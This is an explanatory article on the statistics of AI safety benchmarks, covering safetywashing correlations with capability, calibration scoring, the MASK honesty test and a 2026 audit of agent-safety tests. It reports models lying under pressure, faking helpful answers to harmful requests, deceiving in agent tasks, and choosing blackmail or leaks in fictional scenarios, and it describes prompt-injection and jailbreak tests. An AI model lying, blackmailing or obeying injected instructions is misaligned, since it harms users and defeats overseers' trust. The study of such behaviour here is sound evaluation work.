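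A diagram in *Safetywashing* describes a test as open to abuse if both its correlation and its slope are high. But the paper's method section never defines the slope, and the main tables give only correlations. In the comments on adamk and colleagues' forum post, nostalgebraist pointed out that once the correlation is known, the slope adds information only about how spread out the scores are. They suggested reporting the spread directly, or else only the slope.

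adamk agreed that the spread was the more natural way to put it. If scores barely vary between weak and strong models, adamk argued, the effect of a deliberate safety fix will usually stand out, even if the correlation is high. In the example above, the residual spread is 9 points on one test and 0.6 on the other. A fix that added 5 points would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation on the first, but unmistakable on the second. adamk added that scores can also bunch together for reasons that have nothing to do with the quality of the test.

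Scores on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark have a correlation of −0.50 with capability, but they varied little from model to model, so the more capable models scored only slightly worse.

### The Brier score and calibration

A safety score can correlate with capability simply because of how it is calculated. The clearest example in *Safetywashing* concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so a lower score is better.

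In the simplest version, only the model's chosen answer counts. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and suppose that a fraction p of them are correct. The squared error is (1 − c)² for each correct answer and c² for each wrong one, so the average is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The term (p − c)² is the calibration error. Averaging it over all levels of confidence and taking the square root gives the RMS (root mean square) calibration error. The other term, p(1 − p), is the refinement term. It does not depend on whether the stated confidence was right, and it is close to zero if the model is almost always correct.

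For example, suppose one model is right 90% of the time but always states a confidence of 80%. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another model is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The first model gets the better (lower) score because it is more accurate, even though its calibration is worse.

Ren's team found the same thing in practice. With both measures reversed so that higher means better calibrated, the Brier score on MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. For image-recognition models, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.15. The correlation for RMS calibration error varied by benchmark, and for chat models it reached 0.39 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 0.48 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical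 reasoning. The Brier score's correlations on those two benchmarks were still far higher, at 0.83 and 0.99.

The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy may hardly change. It misleads when people use it to compare models of different ability.

BBQ, a test of social bias, has a related problem. In one part, the passage leaves the answer open, and the model should say so instead of falling back on a stereotype. In another, the passage contains the answer, so the model mainly has to read carefully. Scores on the careful-reading part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the part that leaves the answer open. BBQ includes the careful-reading part for comparison, but Ren's team criticized developers such as Google DeepMind for reporting it as a safety result. This practice seems to have continued, as Desai and colleagues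 found that BBQ's accuracy score agrees more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

### Is a highly correlated test just a capability test?

Ren's team takes a high correlation as a sign that a test probably measures capability. They warn of the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. Some of their best evidence comes from AdvGLUE, a robustness test that takes ordinary language tasks and adds typos, reworded sentences and other changes meant to cause errors. AdvGLUE's correlation with capability was 0.655, compared with 0.617 for the original tasks. If the changes had made the test depend on some separate kind of robustness, the correlation should have fallen.

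Without a comparison like that, a high correlation is weaker evidence that two tests measure the same thing. Mathematics and verbal scores in Lane's college entrance data correlate slightly more closely than TruthfulQA and capability do, but few people would conclude that mathematics and verbal ability are the same thing.

A safety test that correlates strongly with capability can also measure something else. Suppose a safety score is the sum of a capability part and an unrelated honesty part, and the capability part has three times the standard deviation. The score's correlation with capability is then 3/√10, or about 0.95. The honesty part accounts for only 10% of the variance, but a developer who made a model more honest would still raise its score.

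The TruthfulQA results suggest that a benchmark's format also affects its correlation with capability. The 0.81 figure comes from the multiple-choice version. When models answered in their own words and another model judged whether the answers were true, the correlation was only 0.33. It rose to 0.73 when the answers also had to be informative, which stopped models from scoring well by declining to comment. Desai and colleagues likewise found that benchmarks with the same design sometimes agree with each other more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing do.

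Zhu tested whether highly correlated benchmarks can add information, using four benchmarks of paid professional work or the use of software tools. They correlated with academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other, and a standard statistical test did not identify them as a separate group. Yet Zhu could predict a model's score on one of them slightly better from three underlying factors than from one, reducing the average squared error by 3.7% of the variance of the scores. The gain reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. It also appeared for the academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show that professional work needs a skill of its own. But it suggests that one general score can miss information even when all the benchmarks correlate highly.

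### Low correlations and noise

The team takes a low correlation to mean that a test measures something other than capability, but adds that this does not make it a good test. It could be measuring noise. Random error multiplies a test's correlation with any other measure by the square root of the test's reliability. If the true correlation is 0.7 but the safety test has a reliability of only 0.3, the observed correlation will be 0.7 × √0.3, or 0.38, which is below the study's 0.40 cutoff for a low correlation.

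Running the safety test twice would help show whether noise explains its imperfect correlation with capability. If the two sets of safety scores agree closely with each other but not with capability, noise can't be the explanation. Readers often can't check this from published results. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that they typically report a single figure with no confidence interval.

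A repeatable score also doesn't prove that a test measures what its name suggests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can give the same result every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. Comparing different tests of the same quality can help show whether they measure it. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), such tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with tests of other qualities.

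Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. Some of the tests may be poor, or they may measure different aspects of a broad idea such as bias. In either case, a low correlation between capability and scores on one bias test is weak evidence of how capability relates to bias in general.

### Will scaling raise the score?

The forum post takes its title from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods that use growing computing power tend to outperform others in the end. adamk and colleagues apply this to safety. If a safety problem shrinks as capability rises, they argue, ordinary progress will solve it, so safety researchers should work on problems that capability does not solve. *Safetywashing* explicitly makes the causal claim that developers can raise scores on tests such as TruthfulQA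 simply by making models more capable or using more compute.

The correlations with compute add little independent support for this. Among base models, which have not yet had the additional training that turns them into chatbots, compute and the capability score had a rank correlation of 0.965, so almost any other measure will correlate with both to a similar degree.

A forum reader called shash42 objected that the correlations describe how AI has progressed so far, not the tests themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have put more work into safety. Release date could be a strong confounder. In Zhu's 2026 data, it explains about half of the variance in the main capability factor, a correlation of about 0.71. Suppose safety scores also correlated with release date at 0.71, because safety training improved over time, and nothing else linked safety to capability.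 Capability and safety would still correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, but their partial correlation given release date would be zero.

shash42 also pointed out that the correlation for weapons knowledge could turn positive if developers started removing such knowledge from their best models. And someone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could lower its correlation by choosing a suitable set of models.

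adamk accepted that the correlations are not causal and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks a study includes. In adamk's view they are a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist, and they mean most when all the models have had the same kind of training, ideally within one family. The post itself notes that TruthfulQA seemed to be less correlated with scale among weaker models.

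The study's figures support shash42's point. The paper says that its results generally don't change much if base models replace chat models, but for human-written jailbreaks the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models. Presumably a more capable base model is better at carrying out a harmful request, while a chat model's response also depends on how its developer trained it to refuse. For the part of BBQ that leaves the answer open, the correlation changed sign, from 0.31 to −0.37. One stage of training can therefore greatly change the relationship. New models can change it too, as when the correlation in *Safety, or Just Capability?* shrank on a larger panel.

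### What the team recommends

Ren's team wants the creators of safety tests to report each test's correlation with capability and to aim for a low correlation. An alternative would be to keep the correlated tests but use them only to compare safety methods on the same model. The team doubts this would last, because researchers have dropped similar conventions before. The advice covers benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and adamk and colleagues exempt tests that only check whether a model has reached some level of capability.

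The team also asks developers not to claim progress on safety unless safety has improved by more than the gain in capability would predict. In regression terms, the claim should be based on the residual. Suppose a new model is at +1.5 on capability and +1.4 on TruthfulQA. It is far more truthful than average, but the forecast from its capability was already +1.24, so the residual is only 0.16, less than a third of the residual spread. The score is almost no evidence that the developer did anything for truthfulness beyond making the model more capable.

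This advice makes forecasting harder. A safety test that correlates weakly with capability gives researchers a better target, but a capability score predicts its results poorly. If test creators follow the advice, a buyer or regulator who has only a capability score will learn less from it about how a new model will do on their safety tests.

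## The MASK honesty test: a correlation that changed sign

MASK tests whether language models lie under pressure, and is designed so that knowing more facts does not in itself raise a model's score. Capability and MASK scores are still correlated, but two analyses in 2025 disagreed about the direction. The paper that introduced the test in March found that models built with more training compute had lower honesty scores. In June, an independent reanalysis posted on an online forum found that more capable models had higher scores. A forecaster would have predicted a below-average honesty score for a strong new model from the first result, and an above-average score from the second.

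### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

A false statement is only a lie if the speaker believes it to be false. Tests such as TruthfulQA compare a model's answers with the facts, so they can't tell a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the answers with the model's beliefs. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to say something else.

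Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The testers ask the model about it neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions to check that the answers are consistent. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false. They might ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood, or give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. Another language model then identifies the position each answer takes, and a program compares the positions.

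The model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief, and is honest if the two match. A third category covers cases where the model avoids answering under pressure or has no consistent belief. Accuracy is a separate score for how well the belief matches the facts.

The method seems to work reasonably well. The team's hand labels for 150 examples agreed with the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. The team also asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, and its replies matched MASK's classification in 83.6% of cases. But a reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter objected to calling the behaviour dishonesty, because more capable models may just be better at playing whatever role the prompt implies. If so, people could still forecast MASK scores, but the scores would mean something different.

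### Two opposite results

Ren and colleagues looked at 27 models from five families. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score, which is the percentage of examples on which a model did not lie. Other versions of the honesty score gave weaker correlations. The team therefore said it was confident only that models do not become more honest with scale, not that they become less honest.

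The reanalysis compared honesty scores from the public MASK leaderboard with scores on three capability benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles), and LiveBench (a frequently updated mix of tasks).

| Capability measure | Models | Correlation with honesty | 95% interval | Without Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (original paper) | 27 | −0.60 | −0.80 to −0.28 | – |
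| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 0.15 | −0.24 to 0.50 | 0.32 |
| LiveBench | 24 | 0.47 | 0.08 to 0.73 | 0.59 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 26 | 0.52 | 0.17 to 0.76 | 0.58 |

The intervals in the table come from a method by the statistician Ronald Fisher. Correlations cannot go above 1 or below −1, so estimates of a strong correlation scatter unevenly around the true value. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to make the scatter roughly normal:

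z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For Humanity's Last Exam, r is 0.15 and n is 28, so z is also about 0.15 and its standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. The 95% interval for z is 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or −0.24 to 0.54, which converts back to a correlation between −0.24 and 0.50. This panel is consistent with a weak negative relationship, no relationship or a moderately strong positive one.

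The same method can test whether chance explains the reversal. The paper's correlation of −0.60 has a z of −0.69, which is 0.84 below the z for Humanity's Last Exam. The standard error of the difference is √(1/24 + 1/25), or 0.29, so the gap is about three standard errors. The gap for ARC-AGI-1 is more than four. These figures overstate the evidence against chance, because models from the same developer are not independent. If each panel were equivalent to half as many independent models, the gaps would be about two and three standard errors. Chance could have contributed to the reversal, but it probably doesn't fully explain it.

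### Compute or benchmark scores

The two analyses also measured capability differently. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* points out that training compute is a crude measure, because it reduces a model's design, data and later training to one number. Two models with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do.

The paper's appendix lists the scores of 32 models, and the honesty score has a correlation of −0.70 with accuracy across them. The correlation is therefore still negative when capability is measured by a test score instead of compute, which suggests that the choice of measure is not the main reason for the reversal.

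Accuracy is a biased replacement, though. If a model answers the neutral questions inconsistently, MASK scores it as inaccurate on that example but also as not lying. Inconsistency therefore lowers the accuracy score and raises the honesty score, which pushes their correlation down even if capability is unrelated to honesty.

### Evasion counts as not lying

MASK's scoring favors models that evade the question or have no consistent belief, because only lies lower the score. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score in the appendix, 87%. It lied on 13% of the examples and was explicitly honest on only 14%. On the other 73%, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest on 48% but scored lower, at 73%, because it lied on 27%.

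Across the 32 models, the correlation with accuracy depends heavily on how the score treats such cases:

| Honesty score | Correlation with accuracy | Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of examples without a lie (MASK's score) | −0.70 | −0.77 |
| Honest answers as a percentage of honest answers and lies | −0.54 | −0.73 |
| Honest answers as a percentage of all examples | 0.21 | 0.08 |

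Dividing the models into the 21 with accuracy above 60% and the 11 weaker ones shows why. Both groups were honest on 24% of examples on average, but the stronger models lied on 43% and the weaker ones on only 26%. The weaker models were more often evasive or inconsistent, on half of the examples compared with a third for the stronger ones.

Ren and colleagues checked for part of this problem by dropping the examples on which a model had no belief. The correlation between honesty and compute became weaker but stayed negative. They also tried a stricter score, for which they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure. With that score and the same examples dropped, they found no correlation.

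The best score depends on what a user needs. If the worry is false statements, evasion is a reasonable outcome. But a user who needs a straight answer would prefer to count only honest answers, especially since withholding the truth is not classed as lying under MASK.

Scoring alone can't explain the reversal, because the reanalysis used the same score as the paper, but the score may have affected the two panels differently. Scale AI, which helped create the test, reports on its *MASK* leaderboard page that roughly 25 to 35% of every model's cases are evasive or inconsistent. Those cases could account for a difference of about 10 points between two models, but the leaderboard scores range from about 42 to 96.

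### A narrower range of models

A correlation also depends on how much the models in a panel differ in capability. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 in a broad panel. In a second panel whose capability scores have half the standard deviation, the correlation falls to about 0.35 if the regression line and the scatter around it stay the same.

To see why, measure both scores in SDs of the broad panel. The line has a slope of 0.6, and the residuals have a variance of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. In the narrower group, capability has an SD of 0.5, so the forecasts have an SD of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. The total variance of safety is 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73. The correlation is the SD of the forecasts divided by the SD of the actual scores, or 0.3/√0.73 = 0.35. In general, if the SD of capability shrinks to a fraction u of its former size:

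new r = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

The forecast's typical error is still 0.8, but the forecast is less useful than before because guessing the average would now have a typical error of only 0.85.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) compared a measure of honesty with an easy test of whether models could find facts in short documents. All 14 models did almost perfectly on the easy test, making zero to five errors each, while their honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The correlation between the two would have reflected little more than chance differences in a handful of errors, so the study drew no conclusions from it.

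The 32 models in the MASK paper span an unusually broad range of accuracy, from 21% to 82%. The standard deviation of accuracy is 17.5 points across all 32 models, but only 6.4 points among the 21 that score above 60%. By the range-restriction formula, a correlation of −0.70 in the full panel should shrink to about −0.34 in this group, but the observed correlation is +0.13.

A narrower range can weaken a correlation but cannot reverse it if the relationship is linear. The relationship here is probably not linear. Models with low accuracy produce most of the negative trend, and there is little trend among the stronger ones. With only 21 models, the 95% interval for the correlation is −0.32 to 0.53.

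This probably explains much of the difference between the two analyses. The reanalysis could only include models that also had results on other leaderboards, which would have excluded most of the very small ones. Without those, the negative correlation disappears even in the paper's own data. Newer models could then have made the correlation positive.

### How one model can move the line

In a small panel, one unusual model can change the forecast for all the others. Suppose nine models have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1 on both capability and safety, with a correlation of 0.5. The forecast for a model with a capability of +2 is then a safety score of +1. Adding a tenth model with a capability of +2 and a safety score of −2 would lower that forecast.

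The products of the first nine models' scores add up to 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The new model adds 0.9 × 2 × (−2) = −3.6, where the factor of 0.9 allows for the shift in the averages, so the total falls to 0.9. For each score, the sum of squared distances from the mean rises from 9 to 12.6. The new correlation is 0.9/12.6, or 0.07, and the forecast for the next model at +2 falls from +1 to about −0.1.

Adding the same model to a panel of 99 others would lower the correlation only to 0.44. The effect also depends on the model's capability. If its capability had been average instead of +2, the slope of the line would not have changed, and the forecast would have dropped only to +0.8. Models with extreme capability and a large residual move the line most, and the newest models often have extreme capability.

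Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy of the 32 models and was honest on 48% of examples, while no other model exceeded 31%. Leaving it out reduces the correlation between accuracy and the percentage of honest answers from 0.21 to 0.08. It also makes the other two correlations in the scoring table more negative, one of them by almost 0.2.

In the reanalysis, the outlier was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lied far more often than other models of similar capability. Leaving it out raised all three correlations and more than doubled the one with Humanity's Last Exam. This removed two or three data points from each correlation, so the model must have appeared in the panel more than once, perhaps in different versions or settings.

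Reporting the correlation with and without a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro is useful, but a forecaster shouldn't discard the model just because it doesn't fit. It was a major developer's product, and the next model might resemble it.

### Newer models and their developers

The leaderboard suggests that a model's developer matters a great deal. In September 2025, Scale AI listed these scores among others:

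| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 88 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43 |

Claude 3 Opus is much older than most of the other models in this table but scores higher than every model from another developer. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored no higher than the original. The developer could therefore be a confounder. Honesty can also change while capability stays much the same. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, Llama 2 7B's honesty score rose by about 12 points.

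Newer models also often reason at length before they answer, which may make them more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a pay rise they would miss by crediting a colleague. Models from several families chose the honest option more often if they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally helped more. On MASK, Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise scored 82 with thinking mode on and 72 with it off. But o3-mini scored 50, 49 and 47 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so more reasoning doesn't always help.

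Later studies do not settle the direction of the relationship. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models. Most still fit the original paper's negative trend, but two, which the post doesn't name, were far more honest than their compute would predict and were also among the most accurate.

*DecepEval* (2026), which tests models working as agents, found that the relationship between capability and deception depends on the task. When the setting encouraged deception, more capable models generally deceived less in tasks that involved using tools, but slightly more in coding. In long tasks, deception rates were often near 100%, too high to distinguish models by capability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 had similar deception rates despite different capability scores, while Claude and GPT models with similar coding ability had different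 deception rates.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found a similar contrast among openly available models. Meta's Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 11, but gpt-oss-120b showed undesirable behaviour at a substantially lower rate.

A model can also score high on one honesty test and low on another. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the public version of MASK on 12 models, and GPT-5 scored high. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for use by the Dutch government, GPT-5 had the highest factuality score and the lowest honesty score, 0.14, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o.

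Another form of dishonesty is to answer a harmful request with something that only looks like help. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found a correlation of 0.21 between this behaviour and capability across 41 models. Fisher's method gives an interval of −0.10 to 0.49, so the sign of this correlation is also uncertain. The study found no relationship between how often models gave such answers and how often they lied on MASK.

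### The forecast from each dataset

Suppose a new model is 1.5 SDs above average on one of the four capability measures. The table gives each panel's honesty forecast in standard scores, with the paper's rank correlation converted to an r of −0.62.

| Capability measure | Honesty forecast | 95% range | Chance of being less honest than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | −0.9 | −2.5 to +0.6 | 88% |
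| Humanity's Last Exam | +0.2 | −1.7 to +2.2 | 41% |
| LiveBench | +0.7 | −1.0 to +2.4 | 21% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | +0.8 | −0.9 to +2.5 | 18% |

Each row compares the model with the average of its own panel, so the rows are not forecasts for exactly the same model. Even so, a regulator relying on the first row would make the new model among the first to be tested, while one relying on the last row might leave it until later. The ranges overlap so much that an average honesty score would be unsurprising under all four. The ranges would be even wider if they included the uncertainty in the correlations.

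The scores in the paper's appendix also allow a forecast of honesty in percentage points. Honesty scores there average 63%, and the forecast falls by about 0.47 points for each extra point of accuracy. For a new model with 85% accuracy, slightly above the highest in the panel, the forecast is 51%, with a 95% range of about 35% to 68%.

The leaderboard uses a separate set of private questions, but for most models that appear in both places, the two scores are within about 3 points of each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 56 fits the forecast well. If Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was similar to Gemini's, the same line would have underestimated its score by more than 40 points. Knowing the developer would have improved the forecast, but the Claude models in the leaderboard table still range from 72 to 95.

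## The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

The correlation between capability and MASK scores changed sign from one panel of models to another. The correlation between capability and safety can also change sign when only the safety test changes. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a preprint by Youting Wang and four other independent researchers, ran several safety tests on one group of models to see whether one score could substitute for another. The more capable models completed more tasks, but they also chose blackmail or leaks more often in fictional scenarios. They resisted jailbreaks about as well as the weaker models.

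### The tests and the models

The audit concerns agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It examines four safety benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model does | What earns a high safety score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads 571 records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe | Labelling the records correctly |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains an attacker's instructions | Ignoring those instructions |
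| AgentHarm | Receives 44 harmful tasks, each with several steps | Completing as little of them as possible |
| AgentDojo | Does office tasks while an attacker plants instructions | Ignoring the instructions |

The panel had up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers. Some models could not run every test, so the number of models varies by test. AgentDojo had only five, too few to draw any conclusions about correlations.

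The team measured capability by averaging each model's standard scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. It ran both tests itself instead of relying on developers' figures. Both tests mainly measure knowledge, not skill at planning or using tools.

The team then added three tests from outside the four benchmarks. The first measures ordinary task success on 40 retail customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. The second puts the model in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information, and counts how often it avoids doing so over 100 decisions. The third presents 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak prompts.

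### One capability score, three forecasts

Capability had a rank correlation of +0.60 with task success, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Someone who knew only that a model was highly capable would forecast a good result on task success, a poor one on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and an average one on resisting jailbreaks.

The correlation of −0.44 is uncertain. The team used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing models from the panel at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the correlation each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may be no relationship.

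The contrast between task success and blackmail is much clearer. On the 20 models that took both tests, the correlations were +0.60 for task success and −0.41 for blackmail, a gap of about 1 (interval 0.49 to 1.48). The gap stayed close to 1 when the team left out any one developer's models.

The audit doesn't establish why more capable models tend to be worse at avoiding blackmail. Weaker models may often fail to notice that they have something to blackmail anyone with, in which case some of their good behaviour comes from a lack of skill.

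### Adding newer models

In July 2026 the team ran the capability, blackmail and jailbreak tests on newer models, bringing the panel to about 40. Both correlations rose. Using the conversion from ρ to r given earlier, these are the forecasts for a model 1.5 SDs above average in capability:

| Test | Models | Rank correlation with capability | Forecast | Chance of being below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
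| Task success | 20 | +0.60 | +0.9 | 12% |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 21 | −0.44 | −0.7 | 78% |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | 40 | −0.16 | −0.3 | 60% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 21 | +0.08 | +0.1 | 45% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 41 | +0.34 | +0.5 | 28% |

The percentages are rough, because several models score close to 100% on the two safety tests and the scores don't follow a bell curve.

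The correlations between capability and safety may not have changed. The team's interval for the change runs from −0.14 to +0.69 for jailbreaks and from −0.25 to +0.78 for blackmail and leaks, so both intervals include zero. The interval for the new jailbreak correlation, +0.03 to +0.60, excludes zero, and the old correlation was barely above zero, but this doesn't show that the correlation changed.

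The team collected the new models in two batches. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was +0.54 in the first six models and +0.01 in the next 13, which shows how unstable correlations are in small panels. Before collecting the second batch, the team predicted that the correlation for the whole panel would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44. The estimate of −0.16 fell within the predicted range, but its interval, −0.54 to +0.22, included −0.44.

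A different mix of developers doesn't seem to explain the change in correlation. When the team drew sets of 21 models from the larger panel, matching the original mix of developers, the typical correlation was −0.17, almost the same as for the whole panel.

### How the scoring rule changes the answer

A forecast can also depend on how a test converts answers into a score. On R-Judge, a model can miss an unsafe record or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches, and specificity is the share of harmless records that it labels harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

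Across 20 models, MMLU had a correlation of +0.71 with balanced accuracy but only +0.16 with specificity, even though both metrics were computed from the same labels on the same records. For a model 1.5 SDs above average on MMLU, the forecast is about 1.1 SDs above average on balanced accuracy and 0.3 on specificity.

Specificity depends heavily on how readily a model labels records unsafe. A model that labelled every record harmless would score 100%, and one that labelled every record unsafe would score 0%, although neither can tell harmless records from unsafe ones. Both would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which therefore comes closer to measuring that ability.

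Llama 3.1 8B comes close to the second extreme, since it labelled almost everything unsafe. Its specificity was 0.04 and its balanced accuracy 0.52, so its recall must have been about 1. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely raised a false alarm but missed almost half of the unsafe records. Its specificity was 0.97 and its balanced accuracy 0.76, which gives a recall of 0.55.

R-Judge's official score, F1, combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

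F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 301 are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models had a lower F1 than this, even though they could distinguish unsafe records from the rest to some extent.

AgentHarm has a related weakness, because a model that tries to do something harmful and fails still counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score in the main comparison, 0.89, and one of the lowest scores on GPQA, so its apparent safety may partly be incompetence. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separated safety from incompetence in eight models that operate phones. Across those models, general performance had a correlation of 0.91 with taking a relevant action at a risky moment, but only 0.24 with choosing a safe action.

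### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity had a correlation of +0.02. When the team had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. That would have been easy to explain as a trade-off, since models that refuse harmful tasks might also be too suspicious of harmless ones.

A correlation of that size is unremarkable in a panel of seven. If two tests are unrelated, all 5,040 possible orderings of seven models are equally likely, and about a quarter of them give a rank correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. About 14% reach 0.64. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets also had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

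The later figure is also uncertain. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39, and Fisher's method gives an interval of −0.45 to +0.48. The larger panel makes a strong trade-off unlikely, but a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

Whatever the correlation, the benchmarks clearly rank individual models differently. Claude 3 Haiku ranks second of 18 on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge by balanced accuracy. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference, because random halves of each of the three benchmarks rank the models almost identically. The benchmarks measure different behaviour, so their rankings can differ without any of them being wrong. But a developer might pick a different model depending on which benchmark they used.

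### Partial correlation, step by step

Two safety tests can agree simply because both depend on capability. Partial correlation measures how much agreement is left after removing what capability predicts of each. Suppose five models take two safety tests, A and B. In this invented example, 1 is the lowest rank and 5 the highest:

| Model's capability rank | Rank on A | Rank on B | Predicted rank on either test | Residual on A | Residual on B |
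|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 |

Each test has a correlation of 0.5 with capability, so its regression line predicts rank 3 at the middle capability rank and changes by half a rank for each rank of capability. The products of the two tests' residuals add up to 2.5, and each test's squared residuals add up to 7.5, so the correlation between the residuals is 2.5/7.5, or 0.33. Before adjusting for capability, the correlation between tests A and B is 0.5.

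With C standing for capability, a formula gives the same answer without the residuals:

partial correlation = (r between A and B − r between A and C × r between B and C) / √((1 − r² between A and C) × (1 − r² between B and C))

Here that is (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.33. The product in the numerator, 0.25, is the correlation that capability alone would produce. The audit follows the same steps as the table but ranks the residuals again before correlating them.

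The audit's largest partial correlation is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test, +0.72 across 19 models. Adjusting for capability can hardly have changed this figure. Capability's correlation with jailbreak resistance was only +0.08, and GPQA's correlation with AgentHarm safety is about +0.12 among the 18 models with published scores. The adjustment subtracts the product of these two correlations, which is about 0.01.

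Adjusting for capability probably matters more for the correlation between R-Judge's balanced accuracy and task success. Their partial correlation is +0.19. If capability has a correlation of about 0.6 with each, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.36 between them, and the unadjusted correlation would be about 0.48.

Two tests can have a high partial correlation without measuring general safety. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so we would expect their results to be correlated. AgentHarm's partial correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks, which involves no harmful request from a user, was only +0.13.

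The +0.72 correlation is also uncertain. Resampling by developer rather than by model gave an interval of +0.17 to +0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have been +0.46, and the interval would have included zero.

Still, if the estimate is about right, an AgentHarm score would reduce the typical error in forecasting jailbreak resistance by about 30%, while a capability score, with a correlation of 0.08, reduces it by less than 1%. A buyer with no jailbreak result for a new model should look for a result on a similar safety test before turning to capability.

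### Differences between developers

Models with similar capability often differ widely in safety, and much of the difference is between developers. Among models with a capability score of about 0.8, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

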